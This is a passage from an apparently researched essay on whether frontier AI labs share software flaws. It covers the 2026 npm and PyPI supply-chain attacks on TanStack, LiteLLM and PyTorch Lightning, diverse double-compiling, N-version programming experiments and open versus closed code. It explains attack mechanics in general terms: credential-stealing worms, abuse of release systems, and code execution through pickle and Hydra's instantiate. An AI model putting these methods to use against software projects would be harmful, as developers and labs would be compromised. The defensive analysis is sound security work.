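The attacker also seems to have interfered with users' warnings. Users filed four reports on GitHub between 13:13 and 14:07 UTC, and an automated project account closed all of them, the last two in under 90 seconds. A maintainer replied publicly at 14:11, almost an hour after the first report. A user who saw only a closed report might have assumed it was a false alarm.

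### The package worm and OpenAI

Costa lists seven attacks between March 19 and April 30. The first was on Trivy, a software vulnerability scanner, and the last was on Lightning. Investigators disagree about whether one group carried out all seven, but several of the attacks share code.

The malware in the Lightning packages could also spread as a worm. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) explains that the malware searched for credentials that let the victim publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It then added itself to every package those credentials controlled and published new versions. Developers who installed one could lose their own credentials in the same way.

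Part of the 2003 cascade argument applies again, because engineers at competing labs install packages from the same registries. A worm can therefore reach several labs through a package they share, even if the labs aren't directly connected.

On May 11, the attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports 84 malicious files in 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 compromised packages across several projects that day. One was the Python library for using models from the French lab Mistral AI, according to a notice from LiteLLM, an open-source project that gives programs one interface to many companies' models.

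OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirmed on May 13 that the attack had affected two employees' devices. The malware gained access to some internal source code repositories the employees could use and stole a limited number of credentials. These repositories also held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property.

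The TanStack incident at OpenAI is direct evidence that a malicious release of shared software can get inside a frontier lab. It is much weaker evidence of danger to training clusters, because TanStack is web software and the affected devices were on OpenAI's corporate network. The account also comes from OpenAI, although the company hired an outside firm to help investigate. It covers only one lab, so it doesn't show that the worm breached several at once.

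After an earlier incident, OpenAI had started configuring its package installers to refuse very new releases. It says this setting would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not received it yet.

### LiteLLM and the long life of stolen credentials

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March, they used a token exposed by the Trivy attack to publish malicious versions on PyPI. The LiteLLM team said these were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because it controls the registry. The difference is a reason for caution about the 42 minutes reported for Lightning.

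PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations at the time were automatically fetching the newest version. Some of those users may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other packages could install it as a dependency. SOCRadar names MLflow, which many teams use to track machine-learning experiments, as one of those packages. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

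The October attack began on May 27, when someone accidentally published a file containing the master key to the project's platform for running AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The team removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but did not cancel the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token with access to every repository the organization owned, then stole tokens from two engineers.

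On October 21, the attacker set LiteLLM's release system to use a repository with almost the same name as the real one. The project normally required approval for releases from an account locked to a physical device in its office. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

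An outside researcher reported the release after about 27 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it about an hour and 17 minutes later. The response was fast, but it came almost five months after the key leaked. Quarantining a package also doesn't cancel credentials that its code has already stolen, so a lab that deletes the package but keeps the same passwords and keys could be attacked again months later.

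After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored PyPI tokens, the kind the attackers had used, with short-lived tokens that registered release systems can obtain. This could not prevent the October attack, in which the registered system itself published the malicious release.

### What the crowd caught and missed

The table compares the five attacks. For the 2026 cases, "source" means the project's genuine repository.

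| Attack | Way in | Visible in the source? | Time available | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Same package name on PyPI | No | About five days | Not disclosed |
| xz | Trusted maintainer | Only as disguised test files | 34 days | An engineer investigating slow logins |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | No | 2 hours 32 minutes | Users |
| PyTorch Lightning | Probably a stolen publishing token | No | 42 minutes (unconfirmed) to several hours | Automated scanners, then users |
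| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stolen keys and the release system | No | About 1 hour 44 minutes | An outside researcher |

Costa found that the attackers in the spring campaign had not added commits to any project's main branch. Reading the public source code, the kind of review usually associated with Linus's law, would therefore not have exposed the attacks. People and scanners caught them by examining the published packages.

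The malicious releases of 2026 were relatively easy to spot because, to steal credentials, the malware had to read many files and send data to an outside server, and it did so on every machine it reached. The xz backdoor, by contrast, did almost nothing until its owner connected. Code that activated only on a very large cluster would likewise do almost nothing on a scanner's test machine.

The table also includes only discovered attacks. We can't infer from the fast detection of noisy malware how many quiet attacks remain undetected, and the discovery of the xz backdoor depended heavily on luck.

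Waiting before installing new releases would have helped in most of these cases. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases and, according to every published account, the Lightning ones. It would have blocked torchtriton only until December 28, two days before PyTorch's developers learned of it, and would have made no difference to xz.

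### Rebuilding a package from its source

An attacker can hide code in a package because few people check that the package matches its source. For a package written mostly in Python, the check can be simple. Costa compared the files in the malicious Lightning release with those in the January release and traced the attack to four files. Other changes to 28 files were legitimate development work.

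Compiled software is harder to compare because the package contains machine instructions instead of readable code. Two people who compile the same source may also get slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets the same file, bit for bit.

Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare their copy's checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, with that of the published package. If five organizations rebuild it independently and all five checksums match, an attacker who tampered with the published copy must also have tampered with all five builds, or with something they share.

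A signature offers a different kind of protection from a rebuild. LiteLLM's October release had a valid signature because the project's own system had signed it, but rebuilding the package from its genuine repository would have shown that the release differed from the repository's code. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* reports that the TanStack worm could also create valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, which are signed records of how a package was built.

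Anyone who rebuilt xz from the malicious release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. To notice the extra script, they would have had to build from the repository or compare the archive with it. If an attacker puts readable malicious code in the repository itself, every rebuild will include it.

Labs that compile PyTorch from its public source don't need the published PyTorch package, but they still need its dependencies. Engineers can record each dependency's checksum in a lock file, so that the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. This would have stopped the malicious torchtriton package from replacing a copy whose checksum engineers had already recorded, but it doesn't help if the first copy they recorded was malicious.

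### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds can still all be made with the same malicious compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this problem in a 1984 lecture. He showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it compiled a login program, and copy this hidden behavior into each new version of itself that it compiled. An attacker could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source, and anyone who used the infected compiler to rebuild it from that clean source would get another infected compiler.

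David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, diverse double-compiling, and set it out in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose that a lab wants to check a compiler called A and has a different compiler called T. The test has three steps:

1. Use T to compile A's source. The result is a new version of A with different machine instructions, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
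2. Use this new version to compile A's source again. The instructions in the result now depend on A's design rather than T's.
3. Compare the result with the copy of A that the lab already uses. If A's build is reproducible and its program matches its source, the two files should be identical.

If compiler A contains a backdoor that is absent from its source, the files will differ unless the second compiler, T, inserts the same backdoor. T can therefore have flaws, and even malicious code, as long as it has no hidden code that affects this test. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, using Intel's compiler as T.

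An unrecorded setting can also change the output, so a difference doesn't prove that an attack occurred. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to A's source, but not that the source is safe.

A lab can run this test without replacing its normal tools. The lab uses T only for checking, so T can be slow and produce inefficient programs. Similarly, a lab that compares PyTorch and JAX calculations uses the second framework only for checking.

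Labs can use diverse double-compiling to check an open-source compiler that builds their framework's CPU code. The method requires the compiler's source, and NVIDIA does not publish the full source of NVCC, its compiler for GPU code, so outsiders cannot check NVCC this way.

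## Whether separate frameworks fail independently

Diverse double-compiling exposes a hidden backdoor only if the second compiler does not insert the same one. Similarly, separate training frameworks protect the field only if they rarely share a flaw. In the five-lab example, a modest common cause accounted for nearly all of the risk of losing every lab at once. Computer scientists have been testing since the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently.

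### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run on the same input, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings, and the system disconnected itself if the programs disagreed. The method works only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

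Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an anti-missile system that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

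The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment.

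Some pairs were much further from independence than that average. Out of a million inputs, one Virginia program failed on 323 and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000), but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of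 geometry, since the specification was clear about this.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it.

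Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing by users and fuzzers would remove the bugs unique to one framework sooner than the bugs it shares with others. Comparing PyTorch's output with JAX's would not reveal a shared bug if both returned the same wrong answer.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to devise N-version programming, rejected the study, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson described the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which they wrote nearly five years after first presenting their results. The critics complained that students had written small programs as coursework, without a prescribed development method or enough testing. They thought that a more disciplined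 process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own later experiment, the critics removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without measuring whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which determines the outcome of a vote. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had often caused joint failures. They also pointed out that UCLA's testers found five more faults after accepting the programs, and that two of the five were identical, a much larger share than two out of 82. The numbers are small, but they fit the suggestion that shared mistakes survive testing.

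The strongest reply to the critics was a NASA-led experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification, using a method close to the critics' own. One of the critics took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that these programs did not fail independently either.

Diversity still reduced failures in both experiments. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40, a reduction of roughly 94 percent. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the average from about 6,000 failures in a million to 200.

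Knight and Leveson did not know whether their result would extend to other software, and their longest program had about 1,000 lines, far fewer than a training framework. Framework developers also don't work from one specification. PyTorch and JAX have different interfaces, so an exploit for one would seldom run unchanged on the other, even if both contained the same mistake. However, framework developers can read and copy their rivals' code, which the students in the experiment could not do.

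An absence of joint breaches would not prove that separate frameworks fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. The same problem applies to the earlier example's one in 3.2 million chance that five independent stacks all fail. Nobody can watch five labs for millions of years, so a lab that uses such a figure is relying on an assumption about how people write software.

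### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made it easy to repeat the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language to write programs from the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million further inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

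Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13. Programs written in different languages often failed on the same inputs too. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had failed at least once, 81 had failed on exactly the same inputs.

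Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The AI models' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but their groups failed about three times as often as the students' groups. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reference programs and programming languages, but it suggests that more reliable programs can still be worse backups for each other if their remaining mistakes are similar.

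Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 88 percent of the programs that passed an initial screening were fully correct. Majority voting among five programs raised that to 91 percent, 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement.

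The failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so ordinary tests may understate how often an attack on one program would work on another. The researchers did not test the largest frontier models. Stronger models made more distinctive mistakes, so newer ones might do better. However, the best pair of models still did not beat the best single model.

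### Flaws shared by operating systems

Results from real software are more encouraging. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 vulnerabilities published between 1994 and 2011 in 11 operating systems, and counted how many affected both systems in each pair. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen flaw in the first system is also in the second.

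| First system | Second system | Flaws in first | Flaws in second | In both | Share of first system's flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 | 54% |
| OpenBSD | FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 37% |
| Debian | Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 | 31% |
| OpenBSD | Windows 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 | 1% |
| NetBSD | Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

Shared ancestry explains most of the pattern. Microsoft built Windows 2003 on earlier Windows code, and OpenBSD and FreeBSD descend from the same system, while OpenBSD and Windows have very little code in common. When the researchers left out applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, 18 of the 55 pairs of operating systems had none in common.

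A few flaws did affect more than one family of operating system. One error in handling TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected OpenBSD, FreeBSD and two versions of Windows. A flaw in the service that translates website names into addresses affected three kinds of Linux and two versions of Windows. Garcia and colleagues traced the second flaw to BIND, a widely used server program, and warned against running the same server software on otherwise different systems.

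These counts could be too high or too low. The researchers assumed that one exploit would work on every system a flaw affected, though an attacker might need a different exploit for each. The database also sometimes omitted systems that probably had the flaw. The study shows that different systems can have few known flaws in common when their developers start from different code, but it doesn't test for statistical independence, so it doesn't contradict Knight and Leveson.

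PyTorch and JAX are more like OpenBSD and Windows than like two versions of Windows, because different companies wrote them. A lab's fork of PyTorch is more like a new version of Windows, because it inherits any flaws that the lab's engineers haven't removed. DeepSeek's training framework, which is built on PyTorch, is probably somewhere in between.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw in six inference servers

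Copying code can undo this separation. In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, described a set of vulnerabilities it called ShadowMQ. The affected programs used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between processes. Its Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and passes it straight to pickle, which may run instructions contained in the message. The servers accepted these messages over the network without checking who sent them, so anyone who could connect to the right port could run code on them.

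Oligo first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, and then found nearly the same code elsewhere.

| Software | Where the unsafe code came from | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Oligo names no source | October 2024: JSON, a data-only format, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | Oligo names no source | May 2025: a new engine without the flaw became the default |
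| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Oligo names no source | May 2025: the server began to check messages with a secret key |
| Modular Max | vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: msgpack, another data format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | vLLM | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Oligo names no source | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's developers then borrowed from both projects. For the other programs, Oligo describes similar code without showing which project copied which. Their developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function, much as Knight and Leveson's students independently made the same mistakes in geometry.

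The fixes also differed in strength. Meta and Modular stopped using pickle for these messages, which removed the cause. NVIDIA's check keeps out anyone without the key, but it works only while the key stays secret. A vLLM user who chose to keep the old engine would presumably have kept the flaw.

In the seven months between Meta's fix and vLLM's, anyone who read about the flaw in Llama Stack could have searched other projects for the same function.

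Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. A program can use ZeroMQ without pickle, so this count does not show how many servers were vulnerable.

All six programs are inference servers, so ShadowMQ is not direct evidence about training frameworks. It is still relevant to training because labs use such servers for reinforcement learning, and a lab that avoids PyTorch entirely could still run one of these servers beside its training job. An attacker would first have to get into each lab's network, as with PyTorch's communication between workers.

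### One configuration library, three vulnerable projects

Projects can also share a flaw because they depend on the same library. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, traced the 2025 flaws in NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok to their use of Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains.

A model often comes with metadata that describes how to build it, including the names of the software components it needs. Hydra's `instantiate` function reads this metadata and creates the named component. The developers of the three projects expected the metadata to name parts of a model, but the function will call anything callable in Python, including the built-in command that runs text as code. An attacker could name that command in the metadata and supply malicious text for it to run.

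Uni2TS and FlexTok loaded parameters only from SafeTensors files, which cannot contain pickle instructions. This did not protect them, because the unsafe step happened when the libraries read the metadata. In NeMo, the flaw had existed since at least 2020.

Each project fixed its own code after Unit 42 notified it in April 2025. NVIDIA's fix, for example, checks what a name refers to before using it. Hydra's maintainers added a warning to their documentation and wrote a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 found the list easy to evade because Python has several names for the same command. As of January 2026, no Hydra release included the list, so upgrading Hydra did not protect developers who had not heard of the problem.

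In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Hydra is safe if the configuration comes only from a lab's own engineers, so most of these libraries may not have this flaw. But a lab that uses JAX could have the same problem, since Hydra does not depend on PyTorch.

### What labs would still share

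Separate frameworks would leave at least six possible common causes in place. The evidence for them is uneven.

**Package registries.** The worm that reached OpenAI's devices in 2026 came through npm, which engineers use whichever framework they train on, so replacing PyTorch would not have closed that route. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a single lab.

**Python and pickle.** There is also direct evidence that different projects repeat the same unsafe use of pickle, as in ShadowMQ, PyTorch's loading flaws and more recent cases. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, reports that malicious model files could run code through both frameworks. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), published that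 July, describes another flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints. Labs can avoid pickle more easily than most other shared causes of failure because safer formats exist, but they would have to remove it from the surrounding tools as well as the framework.

The structure of the training stack gives strong reason to expect that GPU vendor libraries could make separate frameworks fail together, though the evidence does not come from an attack on several labs. A lab that writes its own kernels for NVIDIA chips, as DeepSeek does, still needs NVIDIA's driver. Training on TPUs avoids this dependence but creates one on Google's software.

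**Shared compilers.** Google's tests of XLA are direct evidence of silent compiler errors, but we can only infer that one such error could affect several frontier labs. Labs that use TPUs could share XLA, and two labs with their own frameworks for NVIDIA chips might both compile them with NVCC. There is less reason to expect a deliberate backdoor like Thompson's, which was a demonstration.

Engineers who change employers may introduce the same flaws into separate frameworks, though the evidence for this is only indirect. They bring habits and design ideas with them, and may rewrite a familiar component in much the same way. Programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without ever meeting, so people who have worked together could be expected to have even more in common. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming still wrote a program whose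 failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience. Engineers who move may also spread knowledge of a flaw and its fix, so their overall effect on security is unclear.

Experiments by Ron and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues are good evidence that AI models make similar mistakes when they write the same program, though neither tested training frameworks. Oligo claims that tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, which is plausible, but it offers no data. Labs might reduce the overlap by having different models write their code. For groups of three programs, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models raised the benefit of voting from 27 to 44 percent of what it would be if the programs failed independently. But in Ron and colleagues' experiment, 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding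 tools failed on exactly the same inputs. Two labs that each had their own model write a new checkpoint loader could therefore get the same flaw.

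## Whether an in-house stack would be safer

A lab that wants to depend less on shared code could write a private framework or modify a private fork of a public one. Several labs could also reduce their common exposure by dividing themselves among two or three public frameworks.

The five-lab example allows a rough comparison. As before, suppose a public framework gives each lab a 5 percent chance of a breach, and that 1.5 percentage points of that come from causes that would remain if the lab changed frameworks, such as a flaw in NVIDIA's driver. Suppose also that a fork has every flaw in the public framework, and that each lab's own changes add a 2 percent chance of a further breach.

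| Arrangement | At least one lab breached | All five breached |
|---|---|---|
| One public framework | 5% | 5% |
| Five private forks of that framework | 14.1% | 5% |
| Two public frameworks | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Three public frameworks | 11.6% | 1.5% |
| Five private frameworks, each as safe as the public one | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Five private frameworks, each twice as risky | 37.3% | 1.5% |

Moving from one framework to two removes most of the avoidable risk of every lab being compromised at once. A third framework, or five private ones, barely lowers that risk further because causes common to all the frameworks remain, while each extra framework gives a thief another chance. Forks make theft more likely without protecting the field, since they keep the shared flaws and add new ones.

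The figures are based on the assumption that attackers would work as hard on each private framework as on a single shared one. In that case, private frameworks would reduce the risk of theft only if each were about five times as safe as the public one.

### In-house frameworks that companies published

A company can write its own framework and still publish the code, as Google did with JAX and XLA, Meta with PyTorch, Huawei with MindSpore and Baidu with PaddlePaddle.

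Google's large test suite missed many of the silent errors that its engineers later found in XLA, so even a company with Google's resources can struggle to check its own compiler. A smaller lab that wrote its own compiler would probably make similar errors and have fewer people to look for them.

PyTorch shows how an in-house framework can become a monoculture. When Facebook's engineers created it, no rival lab depended on it, so a flaw could not have exposed several labs at once. By 2020 it was good enough for OpenAI to standardize on it.

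Because Baidu published PaddlePaddle, outside researchers could test it. Li and colleagues found four bugs there, and developers confirmed them all. All four were in transposed convolutions, which usually turn a small grid of numbers into a larger one, and PyTorch had bugs in the same operations. In both frameworks, one bug in the two-dimensional version came from miscalculating the size of the grid of GPU threads. Two of PaddlePaddle's other bugs involved passing invalid settings to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels. The overlap is another sign that separately written frameworks may not fail independently.

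Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that its developers will act on reports, as the undecided MindSpore reports from Duan and colleagues show.

Among the frontier labs, DeepSeek still builds its private layers on PyTorch. xAI may have gone further, if Musk's statements about its new software in C and C++ are accurate. Such a stack could avoid pickle, but C allows buffer overflows like the one the Blaster worm exploited.

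### What secrecy protects

An outsider who can't read a framework's code has to find flaws by sending it inputs and watching what happens, and a training job accepts few inputs from outsiders. The outsider also can't read bug reports or compare the code before and after a fix, as anyone could with PyTorch's checkpoint loader. A stranger can't join the project under a false name, as Jia Tan did with xz. And an exploit for a private framework works against only one lab.

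A private framework can also be smaller, because a single lab needs only some of the many chips, file formats and kinds of model that PyTorch supports. A lab that wrote a loader for one file format would not have had the flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0's less common loader.

Secrecy can fail, however. *Increased security through open source* (2008) gives the example of Diebold, a voting machine maker whose source code got onto the internet. Researchers then found serious vulnerabilities in it. The paper argues that a closed system seems less exposed at first, but that people eventually find its flaws, and then only its producer can release a fix. Depending on the producer for fixes is a smaller problem for an AI lab with an in-house framework, because the lab would be the producer.

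A frontier lab's code can be exposed too, as the TanStack attack on OpenAI showed. If attackers copied a private framework, they could study it indefinitely, while outside reviewers still could not see it.

Companies that sell closed software have a further problem, because every customer receives a copy of the compiled program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had the model reconstruct plausible source code from such programs, then look for vulnerabilities using both the reconstruction and the original program. The researchers report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. They published no details that outsiders could check, because no vendor had fixed the flaws when they wrote in April 2026.

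In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet announced that the scheduling company would close its code after five years because of AI-driven attacks, while keeping an open version for hobbyists. But a reader commenting on the report in FOSS Force (2026) predicted that improving AI tools for reconstructing source code will soon make all software open in practice. Attackers can also keep studying the versions that Cal.com has already published.

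An AI lab's in-house framework is better protected than a commercial product because the lab doesn't have to give anyone a copy, and no AI tool can reconstruct a program that the attacker doesn't have. But secrecy helps much less once an attacker is inside the lab's network, because much of a framework is written in Python, which is usually stored as readable text, and AI tools can help reconstruct the compiled parts. Secrecy therefore mainly forces attackers to prepare their exploit after they break in, when the lab has a chance to notice them.

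### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge University security researcher Ross Anderson argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under certain ideal conditions. He began with a pattern that engineers see when they test large programs.

Testers find the most frequent bugs first. A bug that causes a failure once every 10 hours on average has about a 0.005 percent chance of going unnoticed for 100 hours, while one that causes a failure once every 1,000 hours has a 90 percent chance. In a large program with many bugs of very different frequencies, the chance of a failure in the next hour after *t* hours of testing and fixing is roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. With *K* = 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in the next 10,000 hours. In security, a failure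 means that somebody finds a usable flaw.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw five times as hard for anyone to find. The same 10,000 hours of testing then find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would with the source. An attacker with the source would need about 2,000 hours to find one of the remaining flaws. Without it, the attacker needs about 10,000 hours, the same as if everyone could read the code.

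This balance depends on testers and attackers working under the same conditions. A lab with a private framework has an advantage, because its engineers can read the source and outsiders can't. The chance of failure then falls to *K/(λt)*, where λ is how many times harder it is to find bugs without the source. Anderson thought this advantage would not last for commercial products, because thousands of outside testers without the source soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. A private framework has no outside testers, so its advantage lasts as long as its code stays secret.

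The formula also gives a rough idea of how much testing a lab would need. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5 and the code is of equal quality, a private framework is as safe as a public one when the lab does a fifth as much testing as everyone does on the public one. But to keep theft from becoming more likely across the field, the private framework must be five times as safe as the public one, so the lab would have to do as much testing as the public framework's whole community. If the source leaked, λ would fall to 1, and the private framework would become five times as easy to attack.

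Anderson argued that open and closed software are equally secure under ideal conditions, not necessarily in practice. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that different types of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions, although small rule changes have made large differences in real auctions. His model assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random and that developers fix them at once. He listed many ways in which real software departs from these assumptions, several of which matter for training frameworks.

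Closed code has a temporary advantage against new kinds of attack. When a researcher publishes one, attackers can immediately search open programs for the same weakness, as they could have done with ShadowMQ, but they need longer to test closed programs for it.

Anderson expected a program's reliability to depend mostly on its newest code, so software that grows quickly may never become much safer. A lab that adds only what its own models need could do better than PyTorch in the long run, because its framework would change less. In its first years, though, a framework written from scratch would consist entirely of new code.

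Open code has the advantage of attracting more hostile testers. Anderson noted that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. For example, when Sky encrypted the television channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Such people would rarely test a private framework before a real attack.

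A system can seem secure because few people have studied it. Few people outside the payment industry had studied the processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A private framework with no known breaches could have undiscovered flaws for the same reason.

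Flaws that are hard to find favor attackers whether the code is open or closed, because a defender has to find them all and an attacker needs only one. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which a tester would find once in a billion hours on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who searched for a million hours would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding that same flaw. If the program had a tenth as many flaws, the attacker would need about 10,000 hours. Having fewer flaws to find is the best argument for a small private framework, although developers could also make a public one smaller.

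### Defects in open and closed code

Comparisons of real programs do not consistently favor open or closed code. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, studied 17 widely used packages and found no significant difference between open and closed ones in how people disclosed vulnerabilities or how vendors patched them. The table gives the average number of days between published vulnerabilities for some of the packages.

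| Type of software | Open package | Days | Closed package | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Firefox 2 | 5.2 | Internet Explorer 7 | 13.3 |
| Email program | Thunderbird 1 | 13.8 | Outlook Express 6 | 120.7 |
| Web server | Apache 2 | 40.6 | IIS 5 | 40.9 |
| Office software | OpenOffice 2 | 63.2 | Microsoft Office 2003 | 19.2 |

Schryen warned against treating these figures as a security ranking, because the packages differ in size and in how many people search them for flaws. He also found no observable difference between open projects that accept code from any volunteer and those that a small group controls.

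Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) used an automated source-code scanner and found 0.61 defects per 1,000 lines in open-source projects and 0.76 in commercial ones. The difference is small, given the stated margin of variation of 0.09. For a standard list of serious web security flaws, the rate was 8.61 per 100,000 lines in open-source Java code and 0.56 in commercial code. Synopsys suggested that commercial developers may fix these flaws because company policies and industry standards require it.

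Synopsys sells the scanner, and the commercial projects presumably belonged to companies that had chosen to use it, so their code may be better than typical closed code. Still, the Java result suggests that a company can greatly reduce a particular kind of flaw by making somebody responsible for it. A lab could do the same for unsafe file loading in its own framework.

Neither comparison covers a frontier lab's private training code, so neither can supply the missing hazard figure in the five-lab example. Anderson wanted researchers to study programs that had split into an open and a closed version. PyTorch and a private fork of it would fit that description. The fork's owner could run the same scanners and AI reviewers over both versions, then publish the number of confirmed flaws per thousand lines for each without revealing the private code.

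### Reviewers, insiders and scarce engineers

Academics test PyTorch and JAX, but not a lab's private framework. The lab could use their published tools, but many of these generate PyTorch programs, so engineers would have to adapt them to the lab's own interface. The lab's AI models could do some of the reviewing, as they could for public code.

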